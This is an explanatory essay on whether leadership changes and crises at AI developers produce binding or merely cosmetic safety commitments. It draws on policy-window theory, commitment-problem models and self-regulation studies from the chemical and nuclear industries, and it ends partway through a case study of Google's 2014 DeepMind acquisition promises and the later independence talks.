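# Leadership Changes and Crises at AI Companies: When They Produce Binding Safety Commitments

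## What a window for change is, and what makes a commitment binding

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, write many of their own safety rules. Some of these rules are in the legal documents that set up the company and specify who elects its board. Others are in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of a framework consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to a specific response if a model reaches a capability threshold set in advance. The response is typically to add protective measures and reanalyze the remaining risk.

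The rules that govern AI companies tend to change slowly. But when a board dismisses a chief executive, a larger company buys the developer, staff revolt or a product causes public harm, the people in charge can rewrite long-standing arrangements within weeks. Political scientists have studied why large changes come in such bursts, and economists have studied how promises made during a burst often fail once it is over.

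### Why change comes in bursts

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of these moments in his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how the US federal government comes to act on some problems and ignore others. He described three "streams" that run side by side, each at its own speed, and rejected the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and a politician picks the best one.

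The problem stream consists of the issues that hold policymakers' attention. Attention can shift suddenly after a disaster, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that even a major event may not hold it unless the event confirms a worry people already had. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists circulate and revise for years until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable to those who would have to adopt them. The politics stream covers policymakers' motive and opportunity to act, including the public mood, the balance of votes and who holds office. Major change needs all three streams at once. Kingdon called the short period in which they can be joined a policy window, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

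A proposal usually has to be drafted before the crisis that makes its adoption possible, because attention moves on before a new one can be written. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are people who keep a favoured solution at hand and wait for a problem to attach it to. In a company, an accident might create the problem and a new board the political conditions for acting on it. If someone has already drafted a clause that lets a safety committee veto releases, the directors can vote on it that week; otherwise they will probably settle for a statement of intent.

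Kingdon's model suits companies better than it may seem, since he built it on the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), which describes choice inside organisations with unclear goals and changing participants. A more serious worry is that researchers apply it loosely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count over 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book and report a standing complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. An analyst who already knows that a rule changed can then nearly always find a window to explain it. It helps to define a window by what outsiders can observe, as a short period in which a leadership change, a dispute, a change of ownership or an incident makes possible major rule changes that would normally fail.

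Kingdon's model explains the opening of a window for change better than the long period of stability before it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied that stability in work on American policymaking from the early 1990s, and *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) restates their theory. A legislature can seriously consider only a few issues at a time, so it leaves the rest to small communities of specialists. Where a single interest dominates such a community, it forms a "policy monopoly", supported by a simple and favourable public image of the subject. The monopoly responds to complaints with small adjustments that keep policy largely stable.

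Pressure can build for years under this arrangement. When the image that supports it weakens, outsiders who had stayed away decide that the issue concerns them, and their involvement draws in others. American civilian nuclear power lost its protected position after opponents replaced an image of progress and expertise with one of danger. Press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The size of the change need not match the size of the trigger. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to a sandpile, on which one more grain may move nothing or start a landslide. Long stability broken by short bursts of large change is called punctuated change.

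Newcomers in these episodes often insist on new rules and institutions, and the institutions remain after public attention has gone. That is the basis for any hope that a crisis can leave lasting safeguards. But Baumgartner and colleagues were describing governments, where courts, legislative chambers and agencies must agree before much can happen. A company has far fewer such obstacles, so its chief executive can adopt or withdraw a policy in an afternoon.

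The organisational version of the theory came earlier. In *Organizational Evolution* (1985), Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli argued that firms go through long "convergent" periods, in which managers refine an existing strategy, and short "reorientations", in which strategy, structure, the distribution of power and control systems all change together. They change together because they support one another. A new safety committee in an otherwise unchanged firm has to work within budgets, promotion rules and reporting lines built for the old priorities. Firms also become harder to change as they grow older, larger and more successful. Tushman and Romanelli argued that long periods of poor performance or large shifts in technology, competition or law create pressure to reorient, and that top executives decide whether the firm responds. New executives are more likely to act because they have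 less invested in the existing arrangements. Most of the evidence for testing these theories comes from other industries.

### How a window opens and why it closes

In a company, windows open in roughly four ways, and a single crisis may involve several of them.

The most common change is increased attention. Directors have limited time, and a safety rule normally competes for it with products, hiring and fundraising. An incident moves the rule to the top of their agenda and makes inaction visible to reporters, customers and legislators, who can ask awkward questions. This attention puts pressure on directors to act but doesn't settle what they should do.

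New leaders create a different kind of opening for change. An incoming chief executive or board did not write the existing rules, so they can change them without embarrassment. They also need to make early decisions that establish their authority, so they are receptive to proposals that are already finished.

Sometimes the coalition that protected the old arrangement splits, as when founders fall out or when investors and researchers who had backed the same leader start to want different things. Anyone proposing a change then no longer faces united opposition, and each faction needs allies and may offer rule changes to get them. What Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly breaks down in much the same way.

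The last route is a shift in bargaining power. For a time, the company needs something that another party can refuse. Key staff may threaten to leave together, an investor may have to sign before a deadline, or an official may have to approve a transaction. Whoever can refuse can ask for more than before, even if nobody's opinion about safety has changed.

These openings all close over time. Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists several of Kingdon's reasons why: the problem appears fixed, people conclude that nothing will happen, the crisis passes, key people change, or no single proposal emerges from the competing ones. In a company, an opening can also close because factions make peace or because the signature has been given and can no longer be withheld.

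A window for change can close once the problem appears fixed, even if it isn't. An announcement can satisfy the press and reassure staff without altering any later decision, so a weak promise may close the window in which somebody could have obtained a strong one. Adoption is therefore little evidence that a company will act differently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful when one of several competing ideas wins formal approval. A company can meet that standard without changing its practice, which researchers on organisations call decoupling.

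### Why promises made under pressure fail

Economists call the underlying difficulty a commitment problem. A person makes a promise under pressure but has to keep it later, when the pressure may have gone. If everyone can foresee this, the promise is worth little even when it is made.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses a formal model to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote. In the model, a rich minority holds power, and in each period there is a probability q that the poor majority can threaten a revolution. When the threat appears, the elite can either tax itself and give the money to the poor while keeping political power, or extend the vote, after which the poor set the taxes.

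Money transfers cost the elite less, because it can stop them as soon as the threat fades. The poor know this. Write G for what a poor person gains in each period of full redistribution, and β for the discount factor, the weight placed on the next period compared with the present one. The vote brings G in every period, worth G/(1 − β) in total. Transfers under elite rule come only when the threat is present, and they fall short of the vote's value by

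β(1 − q)G / (1 − β).

The shortfall grows with 1 − q, the chance that the threat will be absent in any later period. If β is 0.9, for example, the vote is worth 10G. Transfers are worth at most 1.9G if the threat recurs one period in ten, and at most 9.1G if it recurs nine periods in ten. Below some critical value of q, no offer of transfers can prevent the revolution, so the elite gives up power to avoid losing everything.

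A frequent threat makes a transfer of power *less* likely, because ordinary promises become believable when the pressure keeps coming back. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result paradoxical and suggest that it may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the period, instituted a welfare state.

The model applies loosely to an AI company, with management as the elite and staff, investors or officials as the people who pose a temporary threat. If their leverage will soon expire, they should prefer a transfer of power, such as board seats or a veto, to a promise of good conduct. They can do well with less than a transfer of power if their leverage returns regularly, as it does for a regulator whose approval the company needs every year. The model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, but whoever controls enough of a company's shares can often remove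 directors or change their powers.

People in power also distrust reformers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, points out that reformers cannot credibly promise to compensate an elite after it has given up power. A chief executive may want outside checks and still refuse them, fearing how the people given that power would later use it.

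### Binding and cosmetic commitments

A binding commitment is a promise that the company's management cannot drop or ignore on its own without real consequences. A cosmetic commitment is one that the company announces but that changes no decision when keeping it would hurt the company. Neither definition depends on sincerity, since a leader's sincere promise can be dropped by the next leader without consequence, and a court can enforce a promise that was made cynically.

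In an invented example, a developer has promised not to release any model until outside testers have finished with it. A model is ready, but the testers want more time, and the delay would cost the company $300 million. If it releases the model anyway, there is a 50% chance that outsiders notice, in which case bad press and lost customers cost it $100 million. The expected cost of the breach is 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company breaks its promise. Closer monitoring alone would not change this, because a breach that outsiders were certain to notice would still cost only $100 million.

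Now suppose that the company is planning a share sale worth 5 billion dollars to it, and that a public official has the power to block the sale. The official also notices a breach half the time, and blocks the sale after one in five of the breaches noticed. That adds an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 billion, or 500 million, which exceeds the 300 million that the company would save by a breach, so it keeps its promise. Even if the official blocked the sale after only one in ten of the breaches noticed, the company would break even once the bad press is counted.

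This calculation assumes that the official will follow through. But blocking a large sale would anger investors and employees, and an official who expects that anger may back down, so the enforcer has a commitment problem too. The sale also happens only once. After it closes, the expected cost of a breach falls back to 50 million, and the promise is as weak as before unless the official has used the window to obtain something that lasts.

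The calculation also treats the company as a single person, but the people in it have different interests. An executive who gains from an early release may have left by the time the company suffers the consequences, and researchers may resign over a breach that costs little according to the accounts. The calculation predicts whether the company will keep its promise, not whether the promise was a good one, and it leaves out harm to the public. It also assumes that the company must either keep the promise or break it, although the company can often rewrite the promise shortly beforehand.

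Five questions cover most of what decides the matter:

1. **Who can enforce the commitment?** Somebody needs both the legal standing and the will to act on a breach.
2. **Who can change it?** If management can amend the promise alone, it never has to break it.
3. **Can outsiders see whether the company keeps it?** This sets the odds of detection, one half in the example.
4. **What does a breach cost?** The comparison that counts is with the cost of compliance, which in a fast-moving market can be very large.
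5. **Has it held when keeping it was costly?** The other answers are forecasts, and this one is a record.

The last question matters most, but it usually can't be answered yet for a new commitment. If a company has never had to give anything up to keep a promise, the promise is untested and may be either binding or cosmetic.

### From blog post to statute

A reader can make a first guess at the answers from the legal form of a promise. The table lists these forms from the easiest for management to undo to the hardest.

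| Form | Who can usually enforce it | Who can change it | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post or public pledge | Nobody directly; staff, press and customers can protest | Management, at once | A later post replaces it |
| Company policy, including a safety framework | Mostly the company itself | Management or the board | The company can amend it before a breach |
| Corporate charter | Shareholders and directors, through the courts | Board and shareholders together | The people who gain from a change may hold the votes |
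| Contract | The other party | Both parties, by agreement | The other party may waive its rights |
| Statute | A public authority, sometimes private plaintiffs | The legislature | Penalties may be small and enforcement rare |

Most of the industry's early promises took the weakest forms. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts how the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023. Seven of the companies signed in July and the other eight in September. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that companies revise both these pledges and their own safety frameworks unilaterally, and that no body can impose consequences for poor performance. Careful developers also face steady pressure to loosen the terms, because rivals who spend less on safety can undercut them.

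A company's legal charter is the founding document it files with a state. A statement of principles that a company publishes under the title "charter" is only a policy. Changing the filed document generally takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote. A company can also use its legal charter to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. That duty is fairly weak in Delaware, where large American companies are usually incorporated, because only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over it, not the public named in the purpose.

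A contract gives the other party the power to enforce a commitment, which helps only as long as that party's interests include safety. An investor who negotiated a safety clause may waive it in return for a better price.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, shows that even a statute can bind companies weakly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. This gives the frameworks an enforcer they previously lacked and qualifies the bleak verdict on voluntary commitments. The law also makes detection more likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or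 within 24 hours where there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a developer may still amend its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The penalty is also small compared with the 300 million dollars that the company in the hypothetical example would save by avoiding a delay. Even at the maximum fine, it would take 300 violations to match that saving. The fine alone would not make the company keep its commitment, though a public lawsuit might cost it more than the fine.

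The ranking orders promises by how hard they are to change, which is only one of the five questions. A contract condition tied to a multibillion-dollar transaction can influence management more than a statute with a modest fine, at least until the transaction closes.

### The same opening works in both directions

These theories do not imply that change will favour safety. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a system that jumps from one stable level of output to another, which may be much higher or much lower. A new chief executive with no attachment to the old rules can strengthen a release veto or abolish it. The people waiting with a finished proposal may be investors who want a simpler structure, or product managers who have long wanted a shorter testing period.

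Weakening a commitment may even be easier than making it binding. Management can loosen a rule in a voluntary policy with one decision, but making the rule binding requires the consent of whoever must give up power, and often the involvement of lawyers, shareholders or officials. The company also gains immediately from a faster release, while most of the benefit of caution goes to outsiders who have no part in the decision.

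Lock-in also preserves changes that weaken safety. If a dispute ends with the safety-minded directors gone and new voting rules in place, those rules will outlast the dispute just as a new safeguard would have, and the next attempt to restore the old ones will have to wait for another window.

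## What research on other industries found about new leaders, accidents and lasting reform

### New leaders and sudden change

Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested the theory of punctuated change against the histories of American makers of minicomputers, a class of smaller, cheaper computers that grew into an industry in the late 1960s. They tracked each firm's strategy, structure and distribution of power to see how the firms that changed fundamentally had done so. If the theory were wrong, many of them would have changed through a long series of small adjustments.

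A large majority of the firms' transformations were rapid and affected most or all of their activities. Small changes did not accumulate into large ones. The firms were more likely to transform after a major change in their environment or the arrival of a new chief executive.

The evidence for this finding is narrow. More than a decade later, *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* (2005) repeated the test on 50 American bank holding companies and noted that the minicomputer study was still the only one to have tested the theory's central claim on a large sample over time. Minicomputer makers also worked in a turbulent market, where firms that changed slowly may have failed before they finished changing.

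A new chief executive may change little if the rest of the senior team stays. *Executive Succession, Strategic Reorientation and Performance Growth*, a study of the US cement industry from 1918 to 1986, argues that replacing either the chief executive or the senior team leads to incremental change, while replacing both together leads to a sharp break. In *Executive Succession and Organization Outcomes in Turbulent Environments*, Virany, Tushman and Romanelli (1992) found that some minicomputer firms changed their strategy and executive team but kept their chief executive. These firms were rarer than those that changed all three, but their businesses performed better over the long term. The new executives brought fresh knowledge, and the chief executive kept the firm connected to what it already did well. This result doesn't show which approach makes a firm safer, but it does suggest that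 an opportunity for reform can arise under the same chief executive if enough other senior people leave.

How long a chief executive has been in the job may matter too. In *The seasons of a CEO's tenure* (1991), Hambrick and Fukutomi proposed that executives pass through five phases. A new chief executive responds to the mandate that came with the job, experiments, and then settles on a lasting theme. In the fourth phase, convergence, most decisions reinforce that theme. The fifth phase is dysfunction. In their model, executives become less open to change over time because they grow attached to one view of the business and hear from fewer independent sources. They also gain the power to ignore objections.

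Later evidence supports this proposal only in part. *Stale in the Saddle* found that firms with long-serving chief executives were less likely to have a strategy and structure suited to their environment, especially where conditions were uncertain and ownership was concentrated. But *Performance over the CEO Lifecycle* (Wulf, Stubner and colleagues, 2010) found no uniform life cycle in a comparison of executives with short and long tenures. A reformer can reasonably expect a better hearing early in a new leader's term, but can't predict from time in office alone when that opportunity will end.

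### How attention to safety fades after an accident

An accident can redirect a company without a change in leadership. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler examined how long the effect lasts. They built their theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004.

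Of the 146 drug companies studied, 48 had a serious error in the period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), published by the researchers' university. Such an error could lead to a drug being withdrawn for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refusing to approve one, or a new boxed warning on a label. The researchers measured a company's attention to innovation by its patent applications, and its attention to safety by its drug testing and articles about new clinical trials. After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly and both safety indicators rose, but the effect wore off over time.

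The researchers think companies swing between safety and innovation because the two compete for limited attention. Polidoro said no data point in the sample showed a company doing equally well at both. According to the researchers, companies forget the lessons of an error as staff who remember it leave, quiet periods breed complacency, investors become impatient and new executives take over. A safeguard that works can therefore lose support, because each year without an accident makes it look less necessary. A change of leadership can create an opportunity for new rules but also remove the people who remember why the old ones existed.

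NASA's history fits the pattern. After Challenger, the agency set up a new safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. By 2003, pressure to keep to the launch schedule had returned, and managers no longer saw foam falling off the external fuel tank as a threat to flights. Foam then fatally damaged Columbia. An account published by NASA describes the "shocking swiftness" with which the agency lost the lessons of Challenger and concludes that awareness fades over time.

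The drug study's findings have another possible explanation. The FDA can require a company to run more trials after a safety problem, so some of the rise in testing may reflect the regulator's orders, and some of the later decline may reflect the completion of those trials. The study also measures activity, and extra trials do not always prevent harm. Eight years of data cannot establish how long the safety phase usually lasts. Still, both explanations imply that a lasting rule has to depend on something other than management's memory.

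### Reforms that exist mostly on paper

Measuring the decoupling of policy from practice requires a quantifiable promise, such as a share buyback plan. A board announces that the company will repurchase a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and leaves managers less to spend on their own projects. The announcement sets no firm dates, and the company can later buy only a few of the shares, or none.

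In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies at a time when investors were demanding more control over managers. The companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year that a plan was open, companies bought on average 9% of the shares they could have bought.

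The researchers expected powerful chief executives to carry out less of their buyback plans. Their index of power combined how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined under that chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. More powerful chief executives bought back less, but the direct effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in power was associated with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in a year.

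The chief executive's power mattered more when the company shared directors with firms that had announced buybacks and failed to complete them. In Westphal and Zajac's fullest model, companies whose linked firms had bought none of the promised shares had a lower yearly buyback rate than companies whose linked firms had bought all of them. The gap was about 2.2 percentage points when the chief executive had average power and about 3.5 points when the chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful, which is considerable against an average rate of 9%. Directors seem to carry knowledge of how to avoid a promise from one board to another.

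A company may have honest reasons for not buying back shares, such as a lawsuit or a price war that uses up its cash. Westphal and Zajac reply that such random events should not correlate with the chief executive's power or the board's membership. Their argument is persuasive for the pattern across hundreds of companies, but it doesn't establish the motives of any one of them.

Their earlier work found that empty reforms can make real ones less likely. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies adopted long-term incentive plans to tie executives' pay to shareholders' returns, but 54% of the plans never led to a grant. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) used ten years of data from over 400 corporations and found that share prices could rise on the news of a plan even if the company never used it. Adopting a plan in name also made other reforms less likely, including ones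 that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. Copying made the problem worse, because later adopters tended to want the appearance of reform, while early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, according to *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994).

The chemical industry is a closer parallel, because it made promises about safety after a disaster. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash has observed that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.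 In October 1989 the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste and releases, but they chose their own targets and graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, but had never done so.

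To see whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants above a certain size must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

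Companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same lines of business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between firms. There is therefore only weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, but much stronger evidence that it failed to speed it up.

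The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention towards companies that had stayed out. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and that emissions data cannot show whether members became better at preventing accidents. They argue that the companies joined together to protect a shared reputation. A trade association can do that by improving the industry's image, whether or not the plants get cleaner.

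Some companies do keep such promises. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

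This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to extract promises in a crisis, because a company in trouble often has a poor record and is usually acting under threat. Selection probably explains part of the result, since companies that volunteer are more willing to begin with. In practice, a promise made under pressure needs more inspection afterwards than one made freely. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found something similar where no government inspector was involved. Chinese firms holding the same international certificate complied with it to different degrees, depending partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected.

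### A reform that lasted

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another. Their motive resembled the chemical companies', since another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. In his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

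INPO at first relied on peer pressure. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, visit each site about every two years and grade it. The grades are not public, but the chief executives of the operating companies discuss them at a yearly meeting. An executive with a poorly rated plant has to face colleagues who know the business and whose own companies would suffer from an accident there. The chemical industry also tried peer pressure, but it relied on companies to report on themselves, so weak performers were harder to identify.

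The plant owners insure against property damage and lost power through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore costs money before anything has gone wrong. An operator that resented the inspections could not easily leave INPO, because doing so would put its insurance at risk.

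Unlike colleagues or insurers, the regulator could close a plant. King and Lenox record that INPO twice chose to pass its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for years to improve its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism carried far more weight once the plant was earning nothing. INPO sent the company a scathing review of its management, and within months the chairman and the president were leaving.

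American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, when they also had far fewer unplanned shutdowns. It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every American operator joined the institute, which left no non-members to compare. Both INPO and the NRC also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

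Rees attributes INPO's success partly to conditions that reformers cannot simply copy. There were few companies, regulation limited the economic competition between them, and the NRC was what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox conclude more generally that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to punish a company and knowledgeable enough to know when it deserves it. INPO could work with grades kept secret from the public because those with power over a plant could still see whether it kept the rules.

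The chemical industry later moved in this direction. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a report on Lenox's research in the student newspaper Duke Chronicle, an industry representative responded that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that effective programmes share impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and outside coercion.

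### The charge of hindsight, and change without a crisis

Critics of Kingdon's model and similar theories object that analysts recognise a policy window only after something has changed, so no evidence could count against the theories.

The objection is a fair criticism of many historical accounts, but it applies less to studies that start from the event that might open a window. Haunschild and her colleagues started with drug errors, which have dates and public records, and then examined what companies did next. Westphal and Zajac started with buyback announcements and counted the shares that companies never bought back. In both cases, the researchers could have found nothing. Kingdon also pointed out that some windows open on a schedule, as with elections and budgets. A company's equivalents include a planned succession or a financing round that needs investors' consent.

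The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen offered a further reply to this objection in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007). They argued that a period can be open to change without producing any, and that researchers should examine these "near misses" along with the successes. A period counts as open if people with enough power to change the rules were seriously considering it at the time, which minutes, drafts and letters can often establish. An analyst who identifies the opening event first, and then counts the openings that led to nothing or to weaker rules, mostly answers the objection. The remaining problem is that companies rarely publish the drafts that failed.

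A different criticism is that theories of sudden change overlook slow change. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued this in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen developed the argument in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010). They describe four kinds of gradual change. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, people add new rules beside the old ones, which slowly lose importance. In drift, a rule stays the same while the world changes around it. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose.

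An AI company's safeguards could drift even if their wording stayed the same. Suppose a developer promises four weeks of safety testing before each release. If its models become able to work alone for days at a time, four weeks will cover a much smaller share of what they can do, and the safeguard will be weaker.

Mahoney and Thelen also predict which process is likely, based on whether a rule's defenders can veto changes to it and how much discretion people have in applying it. When discretion is wide, drift is likely if defenders can block a formal change, and conversion is likely if they can't. A chief executive who can both rewrite and interpret a safety policy is in the second situation, and may find it easiest to keep the policy's name and change its purpose.

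Romanelli and Tushman's finding that small changes did not accumulate is the best direct reply to this criticism, but it concerned the transformation of whole companies. A single safety rule is much smaller and can wear away in steps too small to count as a transformation. Others doubt that the finding applies widely even to whole companies. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, studied computer firms and argued that the punctuated model is more prominent in academic research than in the experience of many businesses, some of which change all the time.

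The two accounts are reasonably compatible if rules appear in bursts and slower processes then weaken or strengthen them. The drug companies' attention to safety jumped after an error and then declined gradually. Slow change can also strengthen a safeguard, as when Responsible Care added outside checks more than a decade after its founding. That example also involved a sudden shock, because the attacks of September 2001 had just raised fears of sabotage at chemical plants. A study that ends when a company adopts a rule will miss these later changes.

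### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

The minicomputer makers are the closest match to AI companies. The 59 firms in *Executive Succession and Organization Outcomes in Turbulent Environments* were all founded between 1968 and 1971, so like the leading AI developers, they were young technology companies in a fast-moving market. The finding that change tends to come in bursts probably applies to AI companies too. The findings on succession are harder to apply, because a founder who controls the company may not have a successor for decades. In *Stale in the Saddle*, the effects of long tenure were worst where ownership was concentrated and conditions were uncertain. Several AI companies fit that description well, but their leaders' tenures are still fairly short, since Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023.

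Decoupling is likely to be at least as common at AI companies as in the buyback study. A founder who has served longer than the directors and helped choose them would score high on two of the four parts of Westphal and Zajac's index of power. Most of the chief executives in their sample ran old, large corporations whose shareholders could in principle replace them. A founder with a majority of the votes is outside the range of power they observed.

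The INPO model only partly fits AI. There are few leading AI developers, which makes it easier for them to watch each other. But electric utilities mostly served separate territories at regulated prices, so a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor. An AI company that delays a release may lose customers and staff to a rival within weeks. Peer pressure is less reliable among such direct competitors, and a company's demand that its rivals be more cautious may be self-serving. Insurers, customers and officials would have to supply more of the pressure.

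The largest gap is the lack of a comparable measure of safety for AI developers. King and Lenox could compare 1,500 firms because the law required plants to report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. There are also too few AI developers for statistics of this kind. A tendency found across hundreds of companies, such as the modest effect of a chief executive's power on buybacks, predicts little about any single company. For a handful of developers, the more useful evidence is a detailed record of who held which powers when a promise became hard to keep, and how they used them.

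## Google: the purchase of DeepMind in 2014 and the Project Maven protest of 2018

Google has the longest record of safety commitments prompted by leadership changes and crises. In 2014 it made promises to the founders of DeepMind, which it wanted to buy, and in 2018 it made promises to its own staff after the Project Maven protest. Both sets of promises restricted military uses of AI. By the spring of 2026 Google had deleted the 2018 promises and signed a contract that is hard to reconcile with the 2014 ones.

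### What DeepMind's founders obtained

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do most of what a human mind can. Google bought the company in January 2014. The founders could refuse to sell until they signed, and they used that leverage to ask for limits on what Google could do with their work. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology, according to *Deep Mind* (2018), a repost of a Guardian article. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner adds that Google promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Turner, a research scientist, resigned over Google's military work and is a critic of the company, but he saw much of the later dispute from inside.

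Neither company announced the board, which became public through a leak to a news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed it existed and cited it as a sign of the company's leadership on ethics, but would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The Guardian asked both companies several times over the following years and got one answer on the record, in January 2016.

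In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported on a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google's summary, Google and DeepMind signed it the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. The board's members remained unknown, though all three DeepMind founders were rumoured to be among them.

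9to5Google considered this contract solid legal backing for DeepMind. But the board's greatest power concerned a kind of program that did not yet exist, so the board might have nothing to decide for years. And once the sale closed, Google owned and funded DeepMind, the other party to the contract.

### The bid for independence

The founders seem to have recognised the problem, because they spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One proposal would have given DeepMind the legal form of a nonprofit, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which relays a 2021 Wall Street Journal report. Turner says Hassabis wanted a semi-independent board so that a future AGI would not depend on Google's profit motive. Such a board could have let someone outside Google's management enforce the 2014 promises and stopped Google from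 changing them on its own.

Google refused, and on a video call in April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, as Fudzilla recounts from the same Wall Street Journal report. He also said that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Suleyman had a seat on the board, but by then he worked for Google.

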